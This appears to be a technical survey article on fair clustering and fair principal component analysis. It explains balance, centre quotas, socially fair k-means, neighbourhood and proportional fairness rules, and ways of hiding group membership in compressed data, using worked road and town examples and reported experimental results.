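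Loosening the limits slightly can make much shorter distances possible. Kar, Roy and Sahu (2026), in *Subexponential Parameterized Approximation for Group-Fair Euclidean k-Center*, show how to bring the longest distance from any point to its cluster's center as close to the minimum as the user likes, if the limits can be loosened by a chosen factor. A factor of 1.1, for example, lowers a minimum share of 40% to about 36%. The running time grows very quickly with the number of clusters, so the method is probably practical only when there are few clusters.

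### Quotas on the centres

A different rule applies only to the people chosen as centres. An editor who picks ten photographs to represent an archive of 1,000 doctors may want five women and five men. Readers never see which photographs each of the ten represents, so the balance within each cluster doesn't matter to them.

The two towns show that a clustering can satisfy either rule without satisfying the other. Placing one centre in each town meets a quota of one red and one blue centre, and nobody has to travel, but the clusters are completely segregated. Two perfectly balanced clusters can both have red centres, which breaks the quota.

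Quotas make k-center harder to approximate. In *On the Hardness of Approximation of the Fair k-Center Problem*, Thejaswi (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can improve on the existing factor of 3 unless P = NP, even with only two groups that must each supply at least one centre. The proof starts from a problem already known to have this limit, in which certain people can't be centres but still need to be near one. Thejaswi puts these people in one group, adds someone extremely far from everyone else, and gives the group a quota of one. The added person has to be a centre, because otherwise the longest distance would be enormous. That uses up the quota, so the rest of the group still can't be centres.

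### Changing existing clusters as little as possible

A school may want to mix its existing classes without separating more friends than necessary. Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups*, look for the fair clustering nearest to a given one. They measure distance by the number of pairs of people who are together in one clustering and apart in the other.

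This problem can be solved exactly and quickly for two groups of equal size. It is NP-hard for three or more groups, even if they are equal. *Creating Robust and Fair Graph Structures for Connectivity and Clustering* (Chatterjee, 2025) shows that it is also NP-hard for two unequal groups. For g groups, Chakraborty and colleagues guarantee an approximation factor of order g^1.6 if the groups are equal and g is a power of two, and of order g^3.81 for groups of any size. Ignoring constants, with four groups the first factor is about 9 and the second about 200, so the second guarantee is very weak. Chatterjee lists improving these factors and handling overlapping groups among the open problems.

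Counting pairs can also give very different solutions the same score. In the two towns, every perfectly balanced clustering differs from the original in exactly 100 pairs. Putting all 20 people in one cluster creates 100 new pairs, while splitting them into ten mixed couples breaks up 90 old pairs and creates 10 new ones. The count also leaves out how far anyone has to travel.

### Whom balance helps

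Balance is most useful when being in a cluster brings a benefit or a burden. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a lender that offers each cluster of customers a different loan package. If every cluster mirrors the population, no group gets the bad package more often than another. But balanced clusters may contain people with very different finances, so a single package will suit fewer of them. Balance also shares the weakness of demographic parity, since it doesn't restrict which members of a group get the good package.

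People may also value mixing itself, as many do in schools. Dickerson and colleagues suggest mixing only where the extra travel is reasonable given that value. Suppose families in the two towns think a mixed school is worth an extra 10 km per trip. With the school halfway, each pupil travels half the distance between the towns, so mixing is worthwhile if the towns are less than 20 km apart. If they are 100 km apart, mixing makes everybody worse off, but a rule based only on proportions would treat both cases the same.

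People mainly need a fire station or polling place to be close, and it doesn't matter to them who else uses it, so the 1,000 km would benefit nobody. Balance can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. If 60% of voters support one party and every electoral district mirrors the population, that party wins every district. Abbasi and colleagues point out that this is a known form of gerrymandering. Balance can also hide patterns that a researcher wants to find, such as a disease that mostly affects women when patients are clustered by symptoms.

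Exact balance rules are hard to apply to people with several protected traits, even where balance is clearly desirable. Vakilian's method requires groups that don't overlap, so each combination of traits must be its own group. Five yes-or-no traits already make 32 groups, and since every cluster must include someone from each, no cluster can have fewer than 32 people. If one combination has no members, no clustering satisfies the rule. The method of Bera and colleagues handles overlapping traits, but with five traits per person, its guarantee allows a cluster to violate the balance rule by up to 23 people.

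## Fair distances in clustering for groups, individuals and coalitions

When people mainly need a nearby centre, a fairness criterion can limit distances to centres instead of the mix of groups in each cluster. Researchers have defined such criteria for groups, individuals and any coalition large enough to deserve its own centre.

### Six homes on a road

Six people live along a road, at kilometres 0, 1, 3, 4, 7 and 11. The first four belong to group A and the last two to group B. The council can open two clinics, each at one of the homes, and everyone uses the nearer one. Four pairs of locations tie for the lowest total squared distance, 30 km², including the second and fourth pairs below.

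| Clinics at | Distance from each home | Average squared distance, A and B | Individual rule | Coalition rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 11 | 4, 3, 1, 0, 3, 0 | 6.5 and 4.5 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 and 11 | 1, 0, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 3.5 and 8 | Passes | Fails |
| 0 and 7 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 0, 4 | 4.75 and 8 | Fails | Passes |
| 3 and 7 | 3, 2, 0, 1, 0, 4 | 3.5 and 8 | Passes | Passes |

### The worse-off group

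Socially fair k-means applies the worst-group criterion to distance. It chooses the centres that minimise

the highest value, over all groups g, of (1/|g|) × Σ (distance from i to the nearest centre)², summed over the members i of g.

On the road, this picks 4 and 11. Compared with 3 and 7, group B's average falls from 8 to 4.5 and group A's rises from 3.5 to 6.5. The total rises from 30 to 35.

Lloyd's algorithm, the usual method for k-means, alternates between assigning everyone to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala, 2020) keeps the first step but chooses new centres that minimise the larger of two groups' average squared distances from their assigned centres. In each cluster, the best centre lies on the straight line between the average position of group A's members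 and that of group B's, because for any point off the line, some point on it is closer to both. A single weight determines where the centres lie on these lines. Increasing the weight on A lowers A's average squared distance and raises B's, so the algorithm searches for the weight that makes them equal. If no weight does, it puts the centres at the average positions of the group that stays worse off.

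Suppose the clinics can be anywhere on the road and the algorithm starts with clinics at 4 and 11. Only the person at 11 uses the second clinic. Among the other five, A's average position is 2 and B's only member is at 7. Moving the first clinic to 3.71 gives both groups an average cost of 5.4. Everyone is still closest to their current clinic, so the algorithm stops. But clinics at 2 and 9 would lower the average cost to 2.5 for A and 4 for B. The algorithm finds the best centres for given clusters, but those clusters can be poor. Lloyd's algorithm has the same weakness. Ghadiri and colleagues ran both algorithms from 200 random starting points.

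The experiments used three datasets: 48,842 American census records, 13,232 photographs of celebrities and 30,000 credit records. Under Lloyd's algorithm, women's average clustering cost was up to 15% higher than men's on the census data and up to 11% higher on the photographs. On the credit data, less educated people's average cost was up to 12% higher than that of more educated people. Asian and Pacific Islander people in the census data had up to four times the average cost of white people. The adapted algorithm made the two groups' average costs equal on the census and credit data and left a gap of at most 1% on the photographs. It raised the total cost by no more than 4.1% and the running time by 4% to 8%.

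Equality required little sacrifice here, but it is unclear what anyone gained from it. The distances on the census data combine 103 features and measure how poorly a typical record describes a person, which matters only if someone uses that description.

Ordinary algorithms also provide a guarantee. If each person's weight is one divided by the size of their group, the k-means objective becomes the sum of the two groups' averages, which is at most twice the higher average. An ordinary algorithm with an approximation factor of c therefore has a factor of 2c for the fair problem, or mc for m groups. The best k-means factor that Ghadiri and colleagues cite is 6.36, which gives about 12.7 for two groups. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) improves the dependence on the number of groups to order log m / log log m, even if groups overlap. For 100 groups, ignoring constants,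 that is about 3 instead of 100.

### A clinic in every neighbourhood

People in a city expect a shorter trip to a hospital than people in the countryside do, and they are less likely to own a car. *A Center in Your Neighborhood* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2019) turns this difference in expectations into a fairness rule for individuals. With n people and k centres, each centre serves n/k people on average. A person's neighbourhood radius is the smallest distance that includes their nearest n/k people, counting themselves, and each person should have a centre within that radius.

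On the road, n/k is 3 and the radii are 3, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7 km. Clinics at 0 and 7 break the rule because the person at kilometre 3 has a radius of 2 km but has to travel 3 km. On a straight road, opening a clinic at every third home, here 3 and 11, always meets the rule, because the three homes nearest to anyone, counting their own, are in a row and so include one with a clinic.

In two dimensions, the rule can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose 12 people live in three square city blocks with sides of 1 km, one person at each corner. The blocks are far apart, and the city can open four clinics. Each person's radius is 1 km, which reaches the two neighbouring corners. At least one block gets no more than one clinic, and the person at the corner opposite that clinic has to travel 2 km along the streets, or 1.41 km in a straight line. Jung and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the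 rule can be met exactly is NP-complete.

It is always possible to place k centres so that everyone has one within twice their radius. An algorithm can do this by drawing a circle around each home with that person's radius. It opens a centre at the home with the smallest circle, removes everyone whose circle touches or overlaps it, and repeats with those who remain. The chosen circles don't overlap and each contains at least n/k people, so there are at most k of them. Anyone removed lives no farther from the centre than the sum of the two radii, which is at most twice their own radius because the centre's radius is no larger. In the road example, starting at kilometre 1 removes everyone except the person at kilometre 11, so the clinics go at kilometres 1 and 11.

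Jung and colleagues tested a refined version, which looks for the smallest factor it can achieve, by placing 100 centres among 537,514 addresses in Fairfax County, Virginia:

| Method | Highest ratio of distance to radius | Average distance | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood rule | 1.34 | 1.37 km | 10.0 km |
| k-means | 1.46 | 1.22 km | 5.7 km |
| k-median | 1.80 | 1.39 km | 6.4 km |
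| k-center | 2.58 | 1.68 km | 2.9 km |

The new method also spread addresses most evenly over the centres. But it beat ordinary k-means by only 8% on the measure k-means was not designed for, and its longest trip was much longer. The rule allows such trips because people in sparse areas have large radii. That seems reasonable for a library but much less so for an emergency room, since a heart attack is just as urgent in a sparse area.

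### Coalitions that want another centre

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) describes a city with two small, dense districts close together and a sprawling suburb far away. Each of the three areas has a third of the population, and the city can build three parks. Minimising total distance can put two parks in the suburb and leave the two districts to share one. Under the paper's rule, when n people are served by k centres, any n/k of them are entitled to one centre. A set of centres fails if some other site is closer to each of n/k people than any centre in the set.

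On the road, clinics at 1 and 11 fail this test. The people at 3, 4 and 7 travel 2, 3 and 4 km, and a clinic at 4 would reduce these distances to 1, 0 and 3 km.

The rule doesn't require anyone to record race or sex. If one of the dense districts is mostly Black, the rule protects its residents because of where they live. A minority spread thinly over the city gets much less from the rule, because its members would rarely all prefer the same site. In the road example, group B has only two members, too few to object on its own.

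Chen and colleagues find centres with a procedure called greedy capture:

1. Grow a circle around every possible site, all at the same speed.
2. When a circle contains n/k people who don't yet have a centre, open that site and assign them to it.
3. Let the circles of open sites keep growing, and assign anyone they reach.

It opens at most k centres because each one uses up n/k people. On the road, the circles around 1 and 3 both reach three people at a radius of 2 km. If the tie is broken in favour of 1, the clinic there takes the people at 0, 1 and 3, and then the person at 4 when its circle reaches 3 km. Only two people remain, which is too few to open a second clinic. The people at 3, 4 and 7 could then at least halve their distances with a clinic at 4. The council can still open one more clinic, and putting it at 7 removes the objection.

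The procedure can therefore break the rule, but only up to a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. In any coalition of n/k people, at least one member would get no more than 2.41 times closer by switching. Suppose a coalition wants site y, and its farthest member lives r km from y. When the circles' radius reached r km, y's circle contained the whole coalition. Site y didn't open, so an open centre x must already have taken one member, who therefore lives within r km of x. If this person lives s km from y, switching brings them closer by a factor of at most r/s. The farthest member can reach x by way of y and this person's home, travelling at most r + s + r km, so their factor is at most 2 + s/r. The smaller of r/s and 2 + s/r is never more than 1 + √2.

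*Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (2026) shows that some variants keep this guarantee even if open circles stop growing, as long as people can switch centres at the end.

No procedure can guarantee a factor below 2 for every possible map. Chen and colleagues prove this with two distant areas, each with three people and three possible sites, and three centres to place. The distances in each area are:

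| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

One area gets at most one centre. If that centre is at site 1, the first two people would each halve their distance with a centre at site 3. If it is at site 3, two people would halve theirs with a centre at site 2, and if it is at site 2, two would halve theirs with a centre at site 1. Two people are enough for a coalition, so every choice leaves a justified complaint. The same kind of cycle can occur in majority voting.

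### Closing the gap between 2 and 2.41

The gap stayed open for seven years. In June 2026, *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) used a computer search to find a case where no factor below 2.1508 is possible. In August, *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) closed the gap for the common case in which every person's home is a possible centre, by proving that a factor of 2 is then always achievable with centres only at people's homes. The proof was produced by a ChatGPT model, which first failed on the general problem, then solved the case of a single centre and extended that solution.

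The proof first allows the council to split its centres into fractions and spread them over many sites. A game theory theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967 implies that some fractional plan leaves no coalition with a better use of its own share. Each person then gets a circle just large enough to hold roughly one centre's worth of fractions. As in the proof by Jung and colleagues, the council opens a centre at the home with the smallest circle, crosses off everyone whose circle overlaps it, and repeats. Everyone ends up with a centre within twice their circle's radius. If a coalition could more than halve all its distances, it would also have had a better use of its share under the fractional plan, which the theorem rules out.

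| Setting | Factor that is always achievable | Factor below which some cases are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Any distances and sites | 2.41 | 2.15 |
| Every home is a possible site | 2 | 2 |
| Straight-line distances | 2 | 1.15 |
| Roads without loops | 1 | 1 |

*Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* (2025) gives the figures for straight lines. The general case is still open. It is also unknown whether an efficient algorithm can find the solutions that the August proof guarantees, because computing the fractional plan is hard in general. For arbitrary distances, a planner who needs a fast method with a guarantee can still use greedy capture, which guarantees a factor of 2.41.

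### Which notions are compatible

The rules for individuals and coalitions are closely related. Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, prove that if every home is a possible site and the centres meet the coalition rule up to a factor of α, then everyone has a centre within 1 + α times their neighbourhood radius. Conversely, if everyone has a centre within β times their radius, the centres meet the coalition rule up to a factor of 2β, or 1 + β if homes are the only sites.

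The first result follows from the coalition rule. The n/k people within a person's radius r could all ask for a centre at that person's home. Under the rule, at least one of them already has a centre within α × r, so the person in the middle is at most r + α × r from that centre.

These bounds are the best possible, but the factors in the road example are well below them. Clinics at 1 and 11 satisfy the individual rule exactly and miss the coalition rule by a factor of 1.33, because the distance for the person at 7 would fall from 4 km to 3 km. Clinics at 0 and 7 satisfy the coalition rule exactly and miss the individual rule by a factor of 1.5.

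Kellerhals and Peters also borrow a condition from committee elections that guarantees the best known factors for both rules at once. The condition requires that whenever n/k people live within some distance of a possible site, at least one of them has a centre within that distance.

Socially fair clustering can violate the individual and coalition rules by an unbounded factor. Suppose two people live at kilometre 0, two at kilometre 1, and one each about 100 km to the west and east, and there are three clinics. The four people in the middle each have a radius of zero, so the individual rule requires clinics at both 0 and 1. The coalition rule requires the same, since two people are enough to object. One of the remote residents then has to travel about 100 km. If the two remote residents form a protected group, socially fair k-means gives each of them a clinic, and two people in the middle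 have to walk 1 km. That breaks both rules by an infinite factor, because a clinic at their own location would cut those two people's distance to zero. Jung and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use similar examples to show that their rules conflict with ordinary clustering objectives. In this case the ordinary objectives seem right, since a 1 km walk for two people is a much smaller burden than a 100 km journey for one.

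Balance conflicts with socially fair clustering even on the road with six homes. Perfect balance with two clinics requires each to serve two people from A and one from B. The best such plan for the worse-off group puts the clinics at 4 and 7, with the people at 0, 1 and 7 using the clinic at 4 and those at 3, 4 and 11 using the clinic at 7. The two people who live next to a clinic must each use the other one. The average squared distance is 12.5 for both groups, compared with 6.5 for A and 4.5 for B without the balance requirement.

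The individual and coalition rules happen to be compatible with balance on this road. With clinics at 3 and 4, all three requirements are met if the people at 0, 1 and 7 use the first and the others use the second. The two rules are not compatible with balance in the two segregated towns. Each town holds n/k people, so everyone's radius is zero and any mixing breaks the individual rule. Mixing also breaks the coalition rule if a centre can go anywhere between the towns. If everyone from one town has to travel, they would all prefer a centre at home. Otherwise, each town has a centre, and the ten people who travel the full 100 km would all prefer one halfway.

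In *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering*, Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that balance and quotas on who becomes a centre can each be incompatible with several distance-based notions of fairness. However, any balanced clustering can be adapted to meet the quotas too, with a limited increase in the clustering objective, although the reverse doesn't hold. *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (2026) gives the first constant-factor approximation algorithms for k-median and k-means under both requirements.

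### Who is harmed?

Dickerson and colleagues (2024) argue that research on fair clustering rarely specifies how a cluster affects the people in it. In their view, a person's welfare depends on both the distance to the centre and what the centre provides. Balance measures only the mix of groups in each cluster. Socially fair clustering considers only distance, so it can equalise travel to school while sending every child from one group to the worse schools.

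Harm can also come later, from how the clusters are used. A bank might flag customers far from their cluster's centre as suspicious. If a balance rule has moved members of one group to distant clusters, the bank will flag them more often, although nothing about them is unusual. Dickerson and colleagues point out that using one fair algorithm after another doesn't necessarily give a fair result.

The experiments do little to answer these objections. Most use public datasets, some about two decades old, that were collected for other purposes. Balancing diabetes records, as Chierichetti and colleagues did, could hide medical differences between groups. Chen and colleagues tested their coalition rule on data about iris flowers, diabetes patients and network traffic. The k-means results were consistent with the rule on the flower data but conflicted strongly with it on the traffic data. However,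 the points in those two datasets do not represent people with a claim to a centre.

The most direct reply comes from three of the critique's four authors. Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025), in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, build each group's welfare from distance and proportional representation, and give algorithms that maximise either the total or the welfare of the worst-off group. This makes precise the critique's suggestion to mix only where the extra travel is worth it. In the critique's own example, a person's welfare is

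(3 − distance) + 3 × balance of their cluster.

Mixing the groups requires a trip of at least 7 km in one region but only about 2 km in another. Balance everywhere gives each group an average welfare of at most 2, as does socially fair clustering. Mixing only in the second region gives each group an average of at least 3.

Zhang and colleagues report that their methods clearly outperform existing ones on several real datasets. This is encouraging, but a method that maximises a given measure of welfare should beat methods that ignore it. It is harder to tell whether the measure is right. The weight of 3 on balance means that a perfectly mixed school is worth 3 km of travel, and only the families can say whether it is. Dickerson and colleagues recommend asking the people affected, but none of these algorithms includes that step.

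A simpler defence works for some applications. If the centres are bus stops or polling places, distance is a real burden that people already complain about. Dickerson and colleagues cite a 2023 study of race and polling locations in Florida and North Carolina as a rare example of fair clustering applied to a concrete problem. Distance also has a fairly clear meaning when the centres are people or opinions that represent others, as on a citizens' panel or when a moderator picks a few questions from a large audience.

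The defence is much weaker for customer segments, where being far from the typical customer might mean a worse offer or just less accurate advertising. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026), which proposes a new method for balancing clusters, concedes that balance alone doesn't guarantee fair recommendations, screening or prices. It advises users to check fairness where they apply the clusters. For a shop, that would mean comparing the prices each group pays.

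## Equal loss and hidden group membership in dimensionality reduction

Clustering describes each person by the centre of a cluster, and dimensionality reduction by a few numbers. The most common way to choose these numbers is principal component analysis (PCA). It treats each person's measurements as a point in space, with the average person at the origin, and chooses d perpendicular directions v(1), …, v(d). It keeps only a person's position along these directions. The rest is the person's loss,

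loss(x) = |x|² − Σ (x · v(j))², summed over the d directions.

A data point's loss is the squared distance from it to the nearest point that the chosen directions can describe. PCA picks the directions with the lowest average loss, and standard software finds them quickly.

### A hundred people on two lines

Suppose 90 people in group A differ only in one measurement and 10 people in group B differ only in another. On a graph, A lies along the horizontal axis and B along the vertical axis. Both groups are centred on the origin and have an average squared distance of 1 from it. A researcher wants to keep a single direction:

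| Direction kept | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Diagonal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

PCA keeps the horizontal direction, which gives everyone in B the value zero. The worst-group criterion selects the diagonal. At an angle of θ to the horizontal, A loses sin²θ and B loses cos²θ, so the larger loss is smallest at 45°. Compared with PCA, the diagonal halves B's loss but makes the average loss five times as high.

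If the groups were equally large, neither group's direction would clearly dominate in PCA. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in such data, drawing a new sample from the same population can switch PCA from one group's direction to the other's, while the fair solution stays stable.

Giving each group its own direction would lose nothing. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) set this option aside because using different models for different groups raises legal and ethical concerns. Separate directions would also make people hard to compare, since the same number would mean something different in each group.

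### Loss beyond a group's own best

Samadi and colleagues compare excess losses instead of raw ones:

excess loss of a group = its average loss − the lowest average loss it could have with d directions of its own.

Their fair PCA minimises the highest excess loss of any group. In the example, each group could have a loss of zero on its own, so raw and excess loss are the same. They differ when one group is more complex than the other. Suppose B varies only horizontally, with a variance of 1, while A has a variance of 1 horizontally and 1.1 vertically:

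| Direction kept | Loss in A | Loss in B | Excess in A | Excess in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 1.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| About 18° from horizontal | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Vertical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Minimising the worst raw loss selects the vertical direction, which discards everything about B to lower A's loss by 0.1. Minimising the worst excess loss keeps most of the information about B. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) argue more generally in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* that groups with different patterns of variation have different lowest possible losses, so a gap in raw loss doesn't show that the shared directions serve one group worse.

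Excess loss also gives odd results. Compared with the horizontal direction, the direction that is fair by this measure increases B's loss by 0.09 and reduces A's by only 0.01. A still loses more than half of its variation, so the compressed data describe A poorly, even if no single direction could have done much better.

Samadi and colleagues tested PCA on 42 × 42 pixel photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Women's faces had a higher average loss than men's, by up to 10% of the total loss at 20 dimensions. The gap remained when the samples contained equal numbers of men and women, so the shortage of women in the collection doesn't explain it. Tantipongpipat and colleagues reported that women's excess loss was about five to ten times men's. This ratio is much larger than the 10% gap because most of the raw loss is detail that a few directions could not capture for either sex. Neither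 figure measures how recognisable the faces are.

Fair PCA made the two excess losses equal, as it always does with two groups. The new level was roughly midway between the old ones, so women's excess loss fell and men's rose. The pattern was similar in 30,000 credit records, where PCA represented less educated people less accurately than more educated people. With 21 directions, the loss disappeared for both groups because the data had only 21 dimensions.

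### Why fairness may need extra dimensions

PCA either keeps a direction or drops it, which makes the fair version hard to solve directly. Samadi and colleagues therefore relax the problem by allowing any fraction of a direction between 0 and 1 to be kept, as long as the fractions add up to at most d. The relaxed problem is convex, so standard software can find its best solution. That solution is at least as fair as any choice of d whole directions, but it may use more than d directions.

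On the two lines, the relaxed solution can keep half of the horizontal direction and half of the vertical. Each group loses half, as on the diagonal, but the result has two numbers per person. The method of Samadi and colleagues then holds the directions fixed and adjusts only the fractions. This can't help here, because raising one group's fraction lowers the other's. In general, their method needs at most one extra dimension for two groups and k − 1 for k groups.

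Tantipongpipat and colleagues also let the directions rotate. Weighting each axis by one half is the same as averaging the projections onto the rising and falling diagonals, and either diagonal alone gives both groups the same loss of 0.5. The researchers prove that two groups never need an extra dimension.

In the proof, if s directions have fractions strictly between 0 and 1, describing that part of the solution takes s(s + 1)/2 numbers. Keeping the sum of the fractions and the losses of all groups but one unchanged imposes k conditions. When there are more numbers than conditions, the algorithm can change the solution, without increasing the remaining group's loss, until a fraction reaches 0 or 1. With two groups, two fractional directions involve three numbers and only two conditions, so the algorithm can always make one of the fractions 0 or 1. A single fractional direction needs no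 extra dimension, because the fractions add up to at most d.

For k groups, the number of extra dimensions is at most √(2k + 1/4) − 3/2, rounded down:

| Groups | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra dimensions, fractions adjusted only | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Extra dimensions, directions rotated too | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With three groups, the extra dimension can be necessary. Suppose each group varies along its own line through the origin, at 0°, 60° and 120°. If we keep half of each axis, every group loses 0.5. But any single direction is at least 60° away from one of the lines, so some group loses at least 0.75. The best single direction follows one group's line, so that group loses nothing and the other two lose 0.75 each. The fairest solution therefore need not have equal losses when there are more than two groups.

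An extra dimension hardly matters when compressing 1,764 pixels to 20 numbers, but it does when the result has to fit on a flat chart. In tests with four to six groups, Tantipongpipat and colleagues found that the relaxed solution rarely needed an extra dimension, and never more than one. They also prove that the exact problem is NP-hard when the number of groups isn't fixed, even when projecting onto a single direction.

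Solving the relaxation directly is slow when there are many measurements. A faster method runs ordinary PCA 10 to 20 times and raises the weight of whichever group had high loss, much like the algorithm of Diana and colleagues for classifiers. *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (2025) gives another fast method for two groups. In ordinary PCA, adding a direction leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but the fair solution for three directions may share none with the fair solution for two. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) keeps the earlier directions unchanged by choosing fair directions in sequence.

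### What the first improvements cost

Xu and colleagues look for a compromise by minimising

average loss + λ × highest excess loss,

where a larger λ gives more weight to fairness. They prove that the solution is usually ordinary PCA with more weight on the groups that fare worst, and that the first improvements are usually almost free. In one of their examples, lowering the highest excess loss from 1 to 0.9 raises the average loss by 0.004, and lowering it to 0.8 raises the average by 0.015. This happens because PCA has already minimised the average. Tilting its directions slightly therefore barely changes the average, but it can change one group's loss a great deal.

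The example of the hundred people on two lines is an exception. The members of B don't differ horizontally, so a slight tilt barely helps B either. Even for the smallest tilt, the average loss rises by 0.8 for every unit that B's loss falls, so the solution stays horizontal until λ reaches 0.8, then jumps to the diagonal.

Xu and colleagues also used data from wrist activity monitors worn by 6,055 Americans. They compressed each person's average day, recorded as 288 five-minute values, to two numbers. With λ = 0.1, the highest excess loss fell by 18.5% on people whose data the method had not used, and the average loss rose by 0.053%. These are the excess losses by age:

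| Age | Ordinary PCA | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 291 | 237 |
| 18–39 | 151 | 179 |
| 40–64 | 85 | 108 |
| 65 and over | 132 | 150 |

The average loss rose only very slightly, but the excess losses of the other three groups rose by roughly 13% to 28%. Quadrupling λ lowered the highest excess loss by 24.9% instead of 18.5%, but more than tripled the increase in average loss.

### Hiding the group

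Another line of research requires that nobody be able to tell from the compressed data which group a person belongs to. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, consider classifiers h that try to guess the group. The compressed data are fair up to Δ if, for every h in a chosen family,

|P(h guesses A, for members of A) − P(h guesses A, for members of B)| ≤ Δ.

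If Δ is 0, no classifier in the family can do better than chance, and if it is 1, one of them may be perfect. The family might contain every rule that separates people with a straight line or a flat surface.

Hiding the group also brings every later decision made by a rule from the family close to demographic parity, even if nobody yet knows what the decision will be. For example, a lender's approval rule is also a classifier. If it approved 50% of A and 20% of B, one could use it to guess the group with a gap of 0.3. So if Δ is 0.07, no rule from the family can produce approval rates more than seven percentage points apart.

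Olfat and Aswani relax PCA in a similar way and add two constraints. After compression, the groups must have nearly the same average and a similar spread in every direction. The table shows results for five dimensions, with the gap measured on people whose data the method had not used:

| Data | Variation kept, PCA | Variation kept, fair | Linear gap, PCA | Linear gap, fair | Flexible gap, PCA | Flexible gap, fair |
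|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 11.4% | 5.3% | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| German credit | 11.2% | 8.8% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Reoffending | 56.3% | 39.3% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Taiwanese credit | 45.5% | 20.1% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The constraints work well against linear classifiers. On the three credit and reoffending datasets, they achieved little against a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, although they discarded between 21% and 56% of the variation that PCA kept.

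*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the two groups have equal averages in the reduced data, which makes the problem as easy as ordinary PCA. The method finds the direction from one group's average to the other's, removes it from the data and runs PCA on what is left. No weighted sum of the reduced coordinates then correlates with group membership. If both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, equal averages make them indistinguishable.

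Without that condition, the method can fail badly. On the two lines, both groups already average zero, so the method has nothing to remove and keeps the horizontal direction. Everyone in B then has a value of zero, and a classifier can identify them all by checking for zero. Projecting onto the diagonal would completely hide group membership if A and B were spread along their lines in the same way. Kleindessner and colleagues describe a variant that also makes the groups' spreads similar. Another variant aims for equal opportunity by equalising averages only among qualified people, which requires labels.

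### Opposite projections

Although the diagonal can satisfy both notions on the two lines, they can also demand perpendicular directions. Suppose two equally large groups have these values, with all combinations within a group equally common:

| | Horizontal value | Vertical value |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 or 5 | −1 or 1 |
| Group B | −1 or −5 | −1 or 1 |

If we keep the horizontal direction, each group loses 1 unit of variation, the least it could lose, so both excess losses are zero. But everyone's group can be read from the sign of their number. Keeping the vertical direction hides the group completely, because the same values occur equally often in both groups, but it loses 13 of the 14 units of variation and gives both groups an excess loss of 12, the highest possible. Any direction in between leaves the groups with different averages. The two notions conflict here because the measurement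 that best describes people within each group also separates the groups.

Equal loss doesn't hide group membership in real data either. Rathore and Manwani (2025), in *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition*, compressed each diabetes record to two numbers. With a method like Samadi and colleagues', the average loss was 57.25, compared with 57.14 for ordinary PCA. The distance between the two groups' distributions was 2.23, compared with 2.17 for ordinary PCA, so the groups were no harder to tell apart.

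### When somebody uses the data

Samadi and colleagues argue that a description of a population that represents men better than women may be unacceptable regardless of how it is used. This argument is good when the description is the final product, such as a chart in a public health report, but much weaker when the compressed data feed into a decision.

Suppose a lender receives one number for each of the hundred people on two lines. In each group, the half with positive values would repay and the half with negative values would default. Both diagonals give each group a loss of 0.5, so they tie under the worst-group criterion. On the rising diagonal, everyone who would repay has a positive number, and the lender can judge all 100 people correctly. On the falling diagonal, the people in B who would repay have negative numbers and those who would default have positive ones. A lender who doesn't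 know who is in which group will approve people with positive numbers, because this is right for all 90 people in A, but it is wrong for all 10 in B. Under ordinary PCA, everyone in B gets the same number, so the lender would be right about half of them. Equal loss can therefore lead to far better decisions for B than ordinary PCA, or to worse ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion does not cover fairness in later decisions.

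Hiding the group limits later decisions, but it shares the weaknesses of demographic parity. In the bank example, 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay. A lender whose data completely hid the group would have to approve the same share of each, and the compression might have removed the information that distinguishes people who would repay from those who wouldn't. The guarantee also no longer holds once the lender adds other data, such as postcodes.

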